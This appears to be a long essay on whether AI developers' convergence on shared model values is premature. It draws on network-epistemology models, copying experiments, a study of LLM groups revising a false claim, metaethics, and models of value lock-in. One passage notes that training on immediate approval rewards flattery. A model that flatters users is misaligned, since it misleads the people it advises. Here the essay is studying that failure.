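| A trial | Training a model and releasing it | Developers can also try an approach on a small model or examine a rival's |
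| A success or failure | User ratings, complaints and test scores | These can reward the wrong thing, and people dispute what success would be |
| A link | A shared dataset, judge or teacher | Links in the model carry results both ways, while these mostly carry judgments one way |

A developer that abandons an approach can keep learning about it more easily than Zollman's agents can. For example, it could put the daughter's question to a rival's charter-trained model. University groups also test approaches that no company sells. New evidence would stop only if everyone abandoned the approach, because no such model would then exist to question.

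Developers may also drop an approach for reasons unrelated to values. The Apertus team, for example, left the charter stage out of its larger model because of poor mathematics results, which did not show whether the charter led to better advice.

The size of the community is also hard to determine, because there are only a few frontier developers but many open ones. In the model, large communities rarely abandon the better option, which might protect the open developers if they started with independent opinions. But if a hundred teams take their opinions from GPT-4's scores, they may behave more like a single developer.

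### Pooling, reusing and copying

Developers can pool independent evidence. If six developers each paid their own annotators to compare answers and published the results, each would have six times as much evidence. Links in Zollman's model work this way because every agent runs new trials.

Developers can also reuse the same evidence. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback once, and the scores stay the same however many teams train on them. The tenth team to download the dataset adds no new evidence about those answers, although it may learn something new from the model it trains.

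Developers can also copy a conclusion. Distillation comes close to this, although the student model picks up the teacher's stance imperfectly and its developer can train it further. The student learns the stance without access to the comparisons or complaints that led the teacher's developer to it, so the student's developer can't tell whether the stance came from years of testing or from an accident of training. The student's developer may not have intended to copy a stance at all, as with the teams whose models learned GPT-3.5's refusals from WildChat.

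Real sources often mix these. OpenAI's models judged most of the ten collections in Dong and colleagues' mixture, so it pools less evidence than the number of collections suggests. Borrowing a reward model falls between reuse and copying, because developers get its verdicts without the disagreements behind them.

### Six developers and ten trials

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the kind of link matters. Suppose the familiar approach is known to give good advice 50% of the time. The charter really gives good advice 60% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. A developer looks at ten trials of the charter and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The probability of this is

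$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}\approx 0.166$$

Six developers apply the same rule, but get their evidence in different ways.

| Evidence | All six drop the charter | All six keep it | They split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared sample of ten trials | 16.6% | 83.4% | Never |
| Six samples of ten, pooled | 4.4% | 95.6% | Never |
| Six samples of ten, each used by one developer | 0.002% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

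Pooling works better than reuse because it provides 60 trials instead of ten, and a run of bad luck that long is rarer. Keeping the samples separate almost guarantees that at least one developer sticks with the charter, since otherwise all six would have to be unlucky. But all six end up with the better approach only a third of the time. In most of the other cases, at least one developer is using the worse approach and has no reason to reconsider until it hears from the others.

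They therefore have to compare results at some point. If they compare straight away, they have the same 60 trials as the pooling group and will reach the wrong verdict just as often, 4.4% of the time. If every developer that kept the charter runs ten more trials before all six combine their results, the verdict goes against the charter only about 2% of the time. The developers that pooled from the start can't do as well, because in 4.4% of cases they have already stopped testing.

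Separate samples also make it more likely that at least one developer will keep a bad idea. If the charter's true success rate were only 40%, six developers sharing one sample would wrongly keep it 37% of the time, and six pooling their samples would do so 7% of the time. With separate samples, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of the six would keep it, and that developer's users would get worse advice until the developers compared results.

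Reusing data can also mislead outside observers. Suppose the shared sample has four successes in ten trials, and an observer knows that the charter succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the sample should lower the observer's estimate of the probability that the charter is better from 50% to 31%. An observer who sees six developers reject the charter, and doesn't know that they used the same ten trials, might count the evidence six times and lower the estimate to 0.8%.

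The example's errors come from chance, which hardly matters in real preference datasets because they are so large. The danger there is a judge with a consistent bias. Suppose a judge model is biased against answers that begin with questions, and so marks the charter's advice as good only 45% of the time. With a thousand of its judgments, developers would drop the better approach more than 99.9% of the time, and collecting more would make that even more certain. Only a judge with different biases could reveal the mistake. For large shared datasets, having different judges is therefore a stronger reason for independence than having more data.

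### Copying the best answer so far

Zollman's agents never copy each other's choices, so his model can't show what distillation does to a community. Researchers who have studied copying directly usually picture the possible solutions to a problem as a landscape in which height stands for quality. Someone who makes small improvements climbs the nearest hill, which may not be the highest.

One developer may have a polished approach that scores 65 and can never score more than 70, while another has a rough approach that scores 50 but would reach 100 with more work. If the second developer copies the first, its score rises by 15 points at once, but nobody discovers that its original approach could have reached 100. The second developer has made a sensible decision given the scores available, and the first has done nothing wrong.

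Lazer and Friedman showed in a 2007 simulation how this can affect a whole community. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports that a network in which agents saw only their near neighbours outperformed a fully connected one in the long run. Good solutions spread more slowly in the less connected network, which gave agents time to improve other, unfinished solutions.

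People didn't behave that way when Mason and Watts (2012) tested the idea in *Collaborative learning in networks*. They ran 256 online experiments, each with 16 people working on a complex problem who could see some of the others' solutions. Groups did better when information spread quickly, even though the researchers had chosen a type of problem that was supposed to favour slow networks. Mason and Watts attribute this to how individuals chose between exploring and using what they had already found, which depended partly on the network.

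Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result with a different kind of problem. Groups of six people designed a virtual medicine by combining ingredients, with 72 attempts each. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which players could use to make better medicines and unlock more ingredients. These discoveries followed two paths, and after the third discovery on each, players could get further only by combining discoveries from both.

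In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's medicine after each attempt. Half of these groups reached the third discovery on one path and one in three reached it on the other, but none reached both. Each partly connected group was split into three pairs, and players occasionally moved between pairs in the second half of the experiment. Seven of these 12 groups reached both discoveries, and all seven then combined them.

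The fully connected groups had been ahead early on. Their players tended to adopt a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so everyone soon followed the same path. On average, these groups found their best medicine after only 35 attempts. After that, switching to the other path would have meant accepting a worse medicine for a while.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict with the earlier experiment to a difference in how the tasks were structured. Mason and Watts' participants searched a map on which they could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a low hill could always reach a higher one with a single lucky guess. In the medicine task, participants could not make the third discovery on a path until they had made the first two.

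Developers' choices about values partly resemble both tasks. A company can write a new charter for its next model, and Liu and colleagues found that a second round of instruction tuning could undo a strong political lean, so in some ways developers can jump. But the difficulty of changing course that Forethought describes is more like what learners face in the medicine task. That task was also built so that only a combination could win, and it is unclear whether the best approach to a model's values would combine ideas that take years to develop separately.

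Developers who share no feedback could still take the same path by chance. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to do so.

The experiment closest to model development is probably the one in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020). It consisted of 16 data science competitions in which people looked for better solutions to a statistical modelling problem. In every competition, groups in which information spread slowly found significantly better solutions than groups in which it spread fast. This is fairly strong evidence that slower copying can help technical experts, but the competition problem had a score that everyone accepted, and questions of value have no such score.

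How people copy matters as well as how quickly. In simulations by Barkoczi and Galesic, slow networks did better when agents copied the best performer they could see, and fast ones did better when agents copied the majority. Developers seem to do some of each. A team that downloads the top reward model on a leaderboard is copying a leader, while one that picks UltraFeedback because most other teams use it is copying the majority. Dense connections should therefore do more harm when teams copy from leaderboards.

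In a more recent model, Akçakır and colleagues varied how often agents copied a better solution and how often they combined their skills to find one that neither could have reached alone. A line, in which each agent knew only its immediate neighbours, did better than a fully connected network when agents mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. Agents who worked entirely alone often did better than groups whose members could only copy.

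On this evidence, not all contact between developers threatens variety. If one company's safety researchers help another company find out why its charter makes a model worse at mathematics, that company may keep an approach it would otherwise have dropped. Training on the other company's answers does not have this benefit.

### Copying what looks successful

In most of these studies, people know how good a solution is once they see it, but a developer working on values sees only how well an approach does on the available tests. Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated a community with this problem in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*.

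Each run had between 20 and 200 simulated scientists studying an artificial world that contained some real patterns surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network fitted to the results of her experiments. Scientists also swapped data and copied parts of one another's networks. They could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data already collected (its perceived success), while the researchers could check it against the artificial world (its actual success). Across 2,301 runs, the researchers varied the strength of the scientists' "success bias", their preference for copying theories that looked successful.

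On average, success bias made theories look slightly better and left their actual quality almost unchanged, but it helped the worst theories and hurt the best ones. The figures below are typical prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Theories | No success bias | Strong success bias |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | 168.0 | 114.3 |
| Best quarter | 67.7 | 87.5 |

Scientists with a weak theory gained by borrowing from a better one. But scientists who studied the same part of the world also came to make much the same predictions, which left them fewer distinct ideas for building something better. They also often copied the wrong theories, because a network with more capacity could memorise noise in the data, which made it look good and attracted imitators.

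The researchers then used an optimisation program to choose the community habits that would make its theories look as successful as possible. The program selected a strong success bias and the largest networks allowed. The resulting communities looked better than 81% of randomly chosen ones, but their theories were actually better than those of only 32%.

The paper also reports that scientists generally overrated their theories, and more so as the world became more complex. That finding is harder to interpret because the paper describes perceived success as an average error and actual success as an average percentage error, which aren't directly comparable. The results for the best and worst theories avoid this problem because they use only actual success. However, those results depend on the artificial world, and every scientist in a given run copied in the same way and held only one theory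 at a time, as Louis and Dubova acknowledge.

Reward-model leaderboards may be a real case of success bias. A developer choosing a reward model can easily look up its rank on RewardBench, but will find it harder to learn whether the model would train a good adviser. The top reward models there are also closely related, as they would be if developers had copied one another's successes. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* makes a similar complaint about leaderboards for finished models. A top place brings press coverage, investment and new staff, so a company loses money and reputation by trying something unusual.

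The parallel isn't exact. The simulated scientists graded theories on data the theories had already been fitted to, whereas a benchmark mostly tests models on new questions, so overfitting is less likely to raise a model's score. Developers may also have built the top reward models on the same base model because they correctly judged it to be the best. To show that copying had made things worse, someone would have to train assistants with both popular and neglected reward models and compare their advice by a standard that the leaderboard didn't influence.

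There is also a serious argument that success bias would be good for AI values. Louis and Dubova suggest that it suits problems in which avoiding failures matters more than finding the best solution, and choosing an AI's values may well be such a problem. One widely used model that encourages frail people to take foolish risks might do more harm than an exceptionally wise model does good. If so, it would be better for the worst models to copy the better ones, even if the best get slightly worse. But the argument holds only for faults that developers can detect. If every developer copies a leader with a fault that no test measures, the worst models acquire that fault too.

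### Five copies of one model discuss lemons

The studies discussed so far concern people or simple simulated agents. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested transient diversity in groups of language models. Five copies of the same model discussed a false claim as if it were settled, for example that eating only lemons can cure every form of cancer. After four rounds, a message corrected the claim, and Arman checked whether the group gave it up.

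Some groups were also told that they were agreeing too quickly and that each member must find a flaw in the consensus. This message came at random times in one condition, and in another when software detected that the answers were growing too similar. Other groups had fixed roles throughout, including a sceptic and a synthesiser. The table shows how often each kind of group gave up the false claim, out of 310 discussions.

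| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Fixed roles | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Dissent at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when answers grew similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |

In the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, temporary disagreement helped but permanent disagreement did harm, as Zollman's work would predict. Using software to choose the timing may have made no difference, since its advantage over random timing was small enough to be due to chance.

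Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got no benefit, although its answers became more varied after the instruction to dissent. In the lemon discussion, one agent argued that lemons work by changing the body's acidity and another that they make cells recycle their own parts, but all the agents concluded that lemons cure cancer. In a sample of 160 answers given straight after such an instruction, 94% of Gemini's defended the false claim in a new way, compared with 24% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini classified the answers, which could have favoured its own. But when Arman had a Gemini model judge a subset of the discussions again, the Gemini groups still showed no gain.

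Both models are small and well behind current ones, and the experiment can't show why they differed. It tests whether a group that has already agreed can still use evidence. It leaves out the main danger in Zollman's model, that a group can cut off its own evidence by agreeing too early, because the agents received the correction whatever they believed.

Arman's experiment does bear on a proposal for getting variety from a single model. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* accepts that a model criticising itself will tend to keep its blind spots, but argues that prompting copies of one model to reason as, say, an economist and a political theorist can bring some of the benefits of a diverse team. Fixed roles made Arman's groups worse at accepting a correction, though they might still help with inventing new ideas, which the experiment didn't measure.

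Developers could produce the same false variety without any role-playing. Suppose three companies publish different charters but distil their models from the same teacher. All three models recommend a care home for the daughter's father, but the first gives the reason that he would be safer, the second that her brothers can't keep driving over to check on him, and the third that he would see more people. Counting distinct arguments would give three, even though the recommendation is the same. A better test would be to add that his doctor has traced the falls to a blood-pressure tablet and changed the prescription, and see which models change their advice.

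## Whether there is a truth about values to find

In Zollman's model, one treatment cures more patients, and enough trials will show which. The fifth premise is that values resemble treatments closely enough for a community to be wrong about them and find out. But there may be no fact about whether an AI model should put the father's freedom or his safety first. Or there may be a fact that nothing that happens to him or anyone else could reveal.

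The doubt about evidence is a problem even for people who are sure that moral facts exist. Doctors who disagree about a treatment usually agree on what a cure is. Suppose two developers' models each advise a thousand families on whether an elderly father should stay at home, and they give opposite advice. A later survey finds that the fathers who stayed at home broke more bones but enjoyed their days more. Each developer can accept every figure and still conclude that its own approach did better. David Hume pointed out that facts alone can't establish what ought to be, and that the argument also needs a premise about what ought to be. The developers therefore need a view about how to weigh a broken hip against a year of good days before they can call any trial a success.

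### What it would mean for everyone to be wrong

Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts and that some of those claims are true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism*, 2005). On this view, a whole community can converge on the wrong values, and everyone in it would then share a false belief. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, observes that agreeing that an action is right doesn't make it right, just as agreeing that a bomb is safe doesn't make it safe.

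Realists differ over how anyone would discover the mistake, and this affects how well Zollman's model fits. Some compare moral inquiry to science. People start with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise whichever fits worst. Trials can supply new cases, so it helps if somebody is still trying the unpopular option. Other realists compare moral inquiry to mathematics, where careful thought is enough. In that case, philosophers could still find evidence for or against a value by thinking about it after everyone had abandoned it. Early agreement would then do much less harm, though people may think harder about a view that someone still holds.

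An old objection to moral realism is that people disagree so widely about morality. Some realists reply that most such disputes come down to ordinary facts. For example, a developer's model might recommend care homes only because the developer expects them to prevent falls. If residents turn out to fall just as often there as at home, the developer can change the advice without changing any value. Other realists concede that some disagreements would remain even if people agreed on the facts, and attribute many of those to self-interest or strong feeling. Neither reply shows that the remaining disputes have a correct answer.

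Constructivists think that truths about what people ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for whom moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Under T. M. Scanlon's procedure, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A competent father could surely object to a principle that lets adult children move such a parent out of his home against his will, and the constructivist has to ask whether his objection is reasonable. Six companies that agree on the principle without considering his objection have not carried out the procedure, so they can all be wrong.

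Sharon Street defends a version of constructivism that gives the argument less support. She holds that a value judgment is true or false only from a practical point of view, which depends on what a person already values. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued suffering would have reason to torture people. On this view, a community can still be wrong about what follows from its own values. But two consistent communities that started from different values may have nothing to converge on, and neither would be wrong to ignore the other.

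Relativists say that moral truth depends on the standards of a group. The crudest form of relativism would make the fifth premise false, because a society could make a value true by agreeing on it. Most relativists can avoid that result by distinguishing what people in a society currently believe from what its most basic standards imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) applies this distinction to American slavery. Americans were already arguing against slavery before the Civil War, and a relativist can describe abolition as the nation accepting what its own values implied.

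Even with that reply, relativists would struggle to call it a mistake if widely used models gradually changed a society's basic standards. They also have to specify which group's standards count, because people belong to religions, nations and professions that disagree with each other, and a commercial model answers people from most of them.

Expressivists think that moral claims such as "He should decide for himself" express attitudes such as approval, instead of reporting facts as "He has fallen twice" does. Expressivists can still make sense of moral doubt. According to Simon Blackburn, someone who wonders whether she is wrong is wondering whether her attitude would survive if she were better informed or more sympathetic. A community could therefore settle on attitudes that its members would drop if they knew more. Philosophers still dispute whether an expressivist can think that one of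 her own deepest attitudes is mistaken even if it would survive every such improvement.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but think that none of them is true. On their view, no set of values is morally better than another, and the fifth premise fails unless someone restates it in non-moral terms.

### Regret by one's own standards

The argument also works with the weaker premise that people may settle on values they would later reject by their own standards. Every position above except error theory is consistent with this premise, and even an error theorist can accept that people come to dislike how they have been living.

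John Newton, an eighteenth-century English slave trader, is a well-known example of someone whose moral views changed. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it in horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. A realist would say that Newton discovered a fact, while an expressivist would say that his attitude changed as he understood more. Either can add that he condemned his past partly by the standards of a faith he already held when he was trading slaves.

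The American philosopher John Dewey based a method on this kind of correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* sums up his view of value judgments as roughly "try it, you'll like it". A judgment is a prediction that people who act on it will value the results, and it fails if they don't. A woman who loves ice cream but can't digest it learns from her stomach aches that it isn't good for her, and finds that a lactose-free kind gives her what she wanted. She revises what she values without consulting a theory of goodness. In the same way, the daughter might move her father because she thinks safety comes first, then see after six months that he is safe but has stopped talking to anyone, and conclude that she had her priorities wrong.

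But regret is imperfect evidence. If the father stays at home and dies in a fall, the daughter will probably regret her advice even if it was right. People can also be shamed into regretting a good decision. And a lack of regret proves little when people have never seen an alternative. In a town where every elderly parent goes into a home after a second fall, few families would have reason to question this. The weaker premise therefore makes the fourth more important, because people need surviving alternatives to compare their own values with.

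### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill proposed in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of life so that the worth of each could be "proved practically". *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) discusses a 1991 paper in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's own life as the model for such an experiment. Mill's father had brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure was the only good and that its source made no difference. At 20 Mill fell into a depression, and he later credited Wordsworth's poetry with helping him recover. Anderson reads the episode as evidence against Bentham's account of a good life. Schliesser remarks that this kind of test is very first-personal. Mill learned a great deal about himself from it, but one person's experience is limited evidence about what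 is good for others.

In Anderson's later work, the experiments are social. Her main case is the abolition of slavery, where she thinks argument alone did badly. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights at once but would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades, to spare the economy and the slaveholders. He accepted that the rights of both women and slaves were being violated. Anderson concludes that bias explains the difference.

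Slaveholders also wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than the wage workers of the North. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers travelled south to ask for enslavement. This is unusually good evidence about a value question because the people who made the choice risked a great deal to make it, would live with the results, and had somewhere else to go.

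One can object that this shows only what people wanted, not what is right. Anderson's reply depends on her view, close to Scanlon's, that moral principles are those everyone could accept together. On that view, mass refusal bears directly on whether a principle is right. A realist who rejects it can still treat refusal as a check on the biases of the powerful. Anderson compares such checks to blinding in a drug trial, which makes a result more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) extends this into a general test, in which people can judge whether a moral change was progress by how it came about, without assuming the answer they prefer.

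The years after emancipation in the British West Indies show how easily an experiment can be judged by the wrong measure. Members of Parliament had debated whether former slaves would work once they were free. *Jubilee's Experiment* (2023) describes abolitionists who therefore felt they had to show that emancipation was good for commerce and hoped that the hard work of black West Indians would prove it morally right. In the 1840s the islands' economies faltered. Anyone who judged by plantation output would have concluded that freedom was failing, though a family that chose to work less for a planter might have thought it was going well.

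Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that freed people's struggles over the terms of work changed what their societies understood freedom to be. In this way, freed people helped to judge the experiment of emancipation and to correct the standard for judging it while it was under way, which Zollman's agents never have to do. Anderson concludes that everyone affected by an experiment in living should take part in designing and interpreting it, because people are then more likely to notice a systematic bias.

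Abolition also gives us reason not to assume that communities learn such things reliably. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown notes that slavery was fundamental to classical Greece, Rome and many later civilisations, and that slaves periodically attacked it. Yet a lasting and successful campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* reports his explanation, which relies on the political and moral climate that followed the American Revolution. If Brown is right that this was contingent, a society can hold a terrible value for many centuries despite plainly visible evidence against it. This suggests that nobody should count on time alone to correct a value. There may still have been a truth to discover, just as bacteria were causing ulcers during the decades when doctors blamed acid.

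### What developers learn from approval and sales

Developers mostly learn about their models' values from user approval, sales and benchmark scores, all of which are weaker evidence than a person's decision to leave a way of life she has tried. When the daughter clicks a button to approve an answer, neither she nor her father has acted on it yet, and her father can't rate it. In Dewey's terms, her click is closer to a child's "goody!" at the sight of ice cream than to a judgment that ice cream is good for him.

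Suppose that, on first reading, 80 in 100 daughters like the answer that puts safety first and 65 in 100 like the one that puts freedom first. A year later, 50 are glad of the first answer and 70 of the second. A developer that records only immediate reactions will train its model to put safety first, however many reactions it collects. The error could just as easily favour freedom. Training on immediate approval rewards whatever appeals on first reading, which probably includes flattery, as Fein and colleagues' tests of reward models suggest.

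Sales reflect a longer experience with the model, since a customer who regrets taking its advice may cancel. But she may also cancel because of the price, or stay because the model is good at spreadsheets, and the developer sees only whether she kept her subscription. Often the customer is an employer, who doesn't live with the results of the advice. Benchmarks avoid some of this noise by fixing the correct answers in advance, but on a contested question, a high score means only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the answers.

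Street argues against moral realism that evolution favoured moral beliefs that helped people survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs also matched an independent moral truth. The same argument applies to AI models, because training selects values that earn high scores. Realists answer Street that the match needn't be a coincidence if cooperation, which evolution favoured, is itself valuable. Developers can similarly answer that people tend to dislike cruel or useless advice, so their approval tracks something worthwhile. This answer is much less convincing for questions on which decent people disagree, because the ratings then mostly reflect what the raters already thought.

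Customers can at least switch to another company's model. Because switching is so easy, it is much weaker evidence than an escape from slavery was, but it could still be informative if many people left one model for another with different priorities. A value monoculture would remove this evidence, because dissatisfied users would find the same priorities everywhere.

Mill's defence of experiments doesn't straightforwardly cover developers either. Lee's *Experiments in Living* quotes Mill as limiting the freedom to experiment to matters that "do not primarily concern others" and ruling out injury to them. A developer that changes its model's values is experimenting on millions of people, including many, like the father, who have never used the model.

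### When agreement is evidence

When trials are this hard to interpret, agreement among many judges can also be evidence that a value is right. It is much weaker evidence if the judges share a source, like the developers who reused one sample of trials. Suppose each of six judges has a two-in-three chance of endorsing a value if it is right and a one-in-three chance if it is wrong. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the value is right. Six endorsements multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, if the judges are independent, but only double them if five of the judges just repeat the sixth.

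An observer often doesn't know which case she is looking at. Let $c$ be the probability that all six repeat one source. Their unanimous endorsement then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c\cdot\frac{2}{3} + (1-c)\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6}{c\cdot\frac{1}{3} + (1-c)\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^6}$$

| Probability that all six repeat one source | Unanimous agreement multiplies the odds by | Confidence of someone who began undecided |
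|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 98% |
| 1% | 20 | 95% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 69% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

Even a small suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Six independent judges would all endorse a wrong value only once in 729 times, so when six judges do all endorse one, copying is a much more likely explanation than independent error, even if it seemed improbable beforehand. The unanimous verdict of ten models on the hero who punched his friend therefore adds little to one model's verdict, given how much training material their developers may share. A developer that disclosed its judges and teachers would make its agreement with other developers more informative. If disclosure cut the suspicion of copying from 10% to 1%, the same six endorsements would count almost five times as much.

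Judges who never communicate can still share a bias. If they would all endorse a value whether or not it was right, their agreement isn't evidence that it is right. Civilisations that had little contact with each other accepted slavery, and a historian who counted each as an independent witness would have found strong evidence in its favour. But the people whose opinions counted in those societies were mostly not slaves, and the slaves who rebelled disagreed. Agreement is worth most when it includes people who stand to lose by it. A care-home owner who advises an elderly man to stay at home is more persuasive than six relatives who advise him to move into care and would otherwise have to drive over to check on him.

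This reasoning doesn't require moral realism. For a constructivist, the judges are more or less likely to detect whether a principle would survive the right procedure, and for an expressivist, whether an attitude would survive better information.

### Disagreement that should last

Pluralists object to the ideal of transient diversity. It suits medicine, where patients should stop getting the worse drug once the trials are over. But Isaiah Berlin thought that many genuine goods, such as liberty and equality, conflict and have no common measure. David Wong argues that there is more than one true morality. In his view, human nature and the needs of social life rule out many moralities (he thinks any acceptable one must include some form of returning good for good), but several remain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these often share values but give them different priorities,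 which are what a value profile measures. If Wong is right, a community would be mistaken to settle on one balance between freedom and safety, even after testing every reasonable balance for a century.

Objectivists ask why we should think two goods are impossible to compare rather than just hard to compare. History also gives them some support. People can't easily tell whether their disagreement is permanent or just unresolved, and a tolerant observer in 1750 could have regarded slavery as a reasonable difference between societies. Wong's constraints are meant to prevent this mistake, but people have to discover what the constraints exclude, and abolition suggests that this can take a very long time.

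It seems sensible, then, to hope for agreement about what to exclude and to expect lasting disagreement about some of the rest. Developers could agree that a model must never help a son frighten his father out of his house, because fathers everywhere would refuse to live under a rule that allowed it. They would have no such reason to agree on how many falls are too many. John Rawls points out that people who disagree about what to value still have to agree on what to do. A model has to say something to the daughter, so its developer has to choose a default.

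Pluralism weakens the argument against a value monoculture by undermining the hope that diversity will lead to a single best answer. But it also strengthens the argument, because it means that a monoculture could do harm even if its values were good. If every model leaned towards safety, many fathers who would reasonably have accepted the risk of a fall would face families whose advisers had all advised against it. More varied advice would help those fathers, and it need not come from different companies. A single model could provide some of that variety by asking a daughter what her father cared about.

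## When convergence is too early, and what variety costs

Testing has to end at some point, because some people get the worse advice while it continues. Developers agree too early if more testing would be expected to do more good than harm. That depends heavily on how long a mistake would last, and so on the sixth premise, that agreement on values would be hard to undo.

Suppose developers lean towards models that put the father's safety first, and are 70% sure that this is the better approach. Agreeing now would be premature, and they should test for another year, if

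$$p\,q\,L\,T > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the favoured approach is worse (0.3), and $q$ is the chance that a year of comparisons would reveal this if it were true. $L$ is the harm done in each year that everyone uses the worse approach, $T$ is the number of years the mistake would last, and $C$ is the combined expense and harm of the extra year of testing. Let $q$ be 0.5 and $L$ be 1,000 families misadvised a year. Suppose $C$ is equivalent to misadvising 400 families, counting both the developers' expenses and the people who get the worse approach in the meantime.

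| Years a mistake would last | Families that testing can be expected to spare | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Agree now |
| 3 | 450 | Keep testing |
| 20 | 3,000 | Keep testing |

The two choices break even at 2.7 years, or at 16 years if the developers were 95% sure. As results come in, the developers become either less doubtful or less likely to learn anything new, so agreement is no longer premature.

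Agreement can itself lengthen $T$, because it removes the rival advice that would help families and researchers notice a mistake.

### How quickly developers can change course

Developers replace their models often, which suggests that $T$ is short. They also revise their principles. In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wanted models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It also changed some default behaviours and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

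OpenAI's update to its Model Spec is limited evidence of reversibility. It shows that OpenAI can easily change its wording and some defaults, but not that it could easily adopt very different values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. Changing the text also doesn't immediately change the models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

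*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives several other reasons why early choices could persist. Developers build up training data that suits those choices, and each generation of models helps to build the next. The public's expectations may matter as much, and they could sustain themselves whichever kind of assistant people get used to. People used to assistants with ethical commitments will be horrified by one that helps with something cruel, but if they get used to assistants that help with anything legal, companies will build to that expectation instead.

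MacAskill and Davidson also discuss an objection that counts against the sixth premise: competition may determine models' values so tightly that today's choices soon stop having an effect. They reply that companies with very different cultures succeed, and that market pressure hardly affects how a model behaves in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis. They add that the leading companies may converge on similar approaches by copying what seems to work for one another, in which case variety would be lost even though competition allowed it.

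A developer can also retrain its models often without testing them often. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, argues that AI can greatly speed up learning about facts, but that people's values still change at a human pace. A developer can replace a model in a few months, while the daughter may need a year to know whether she regrets its advice. By then the developer may have trained two more models on the approval of people who had only just read the answers they were rating.

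*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) adds a technical worry that models become harder to steer as they become more capable, and predicts that beyond some threshold, reversing their settled preferences becomes increasingly difficult. To test this, researchers would measure how much training must change a model to remove one of its refusals, and what abilities the model loses in the process. These are predictions, not results. Liu and colleagues reset a Llama model's political lean with a second round of instruction tuning, but the model was small, so their success doesn't rule out the worry.

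### When models learn from people who learned from them

Retraining corrects a mistake only if the new data are better than the old. An old model's answers can get into the new data through chatbot text on the web, or through users and annotators whose judgments the model has influenced.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models the second route. A group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement, with some random error, and tells an AI adviser what they now believe. The adviser combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, and the adviser counts that opinion again in the next round.

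Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. If there are $N$ agents including the adviser, its confidence returns to it two rounds later multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is no more than 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. The earliest measurements then decide the outcome, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 people and one adviser, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. Zollman's communities go wrong because they stop collecting evidence, whereas these people keep collecting it after it can no longer change the outcome.

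The theorem does not give the size of the error. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the model's equations give a typical final error less than a tenth as large as the error in one person's single measurement, because even the early errors of 100 people largely cancel out. The false certainty may do more damage than the error, because the group would barely respond if the right answer later changed, as it does in Tomašev and colleagues' model of changing social norms.

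People in the model also never realise that the adviser is repeating them, and they never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues note that real people tend to give each source less weight in a larger group, and that both this and fact-checking work against the effect in the model.

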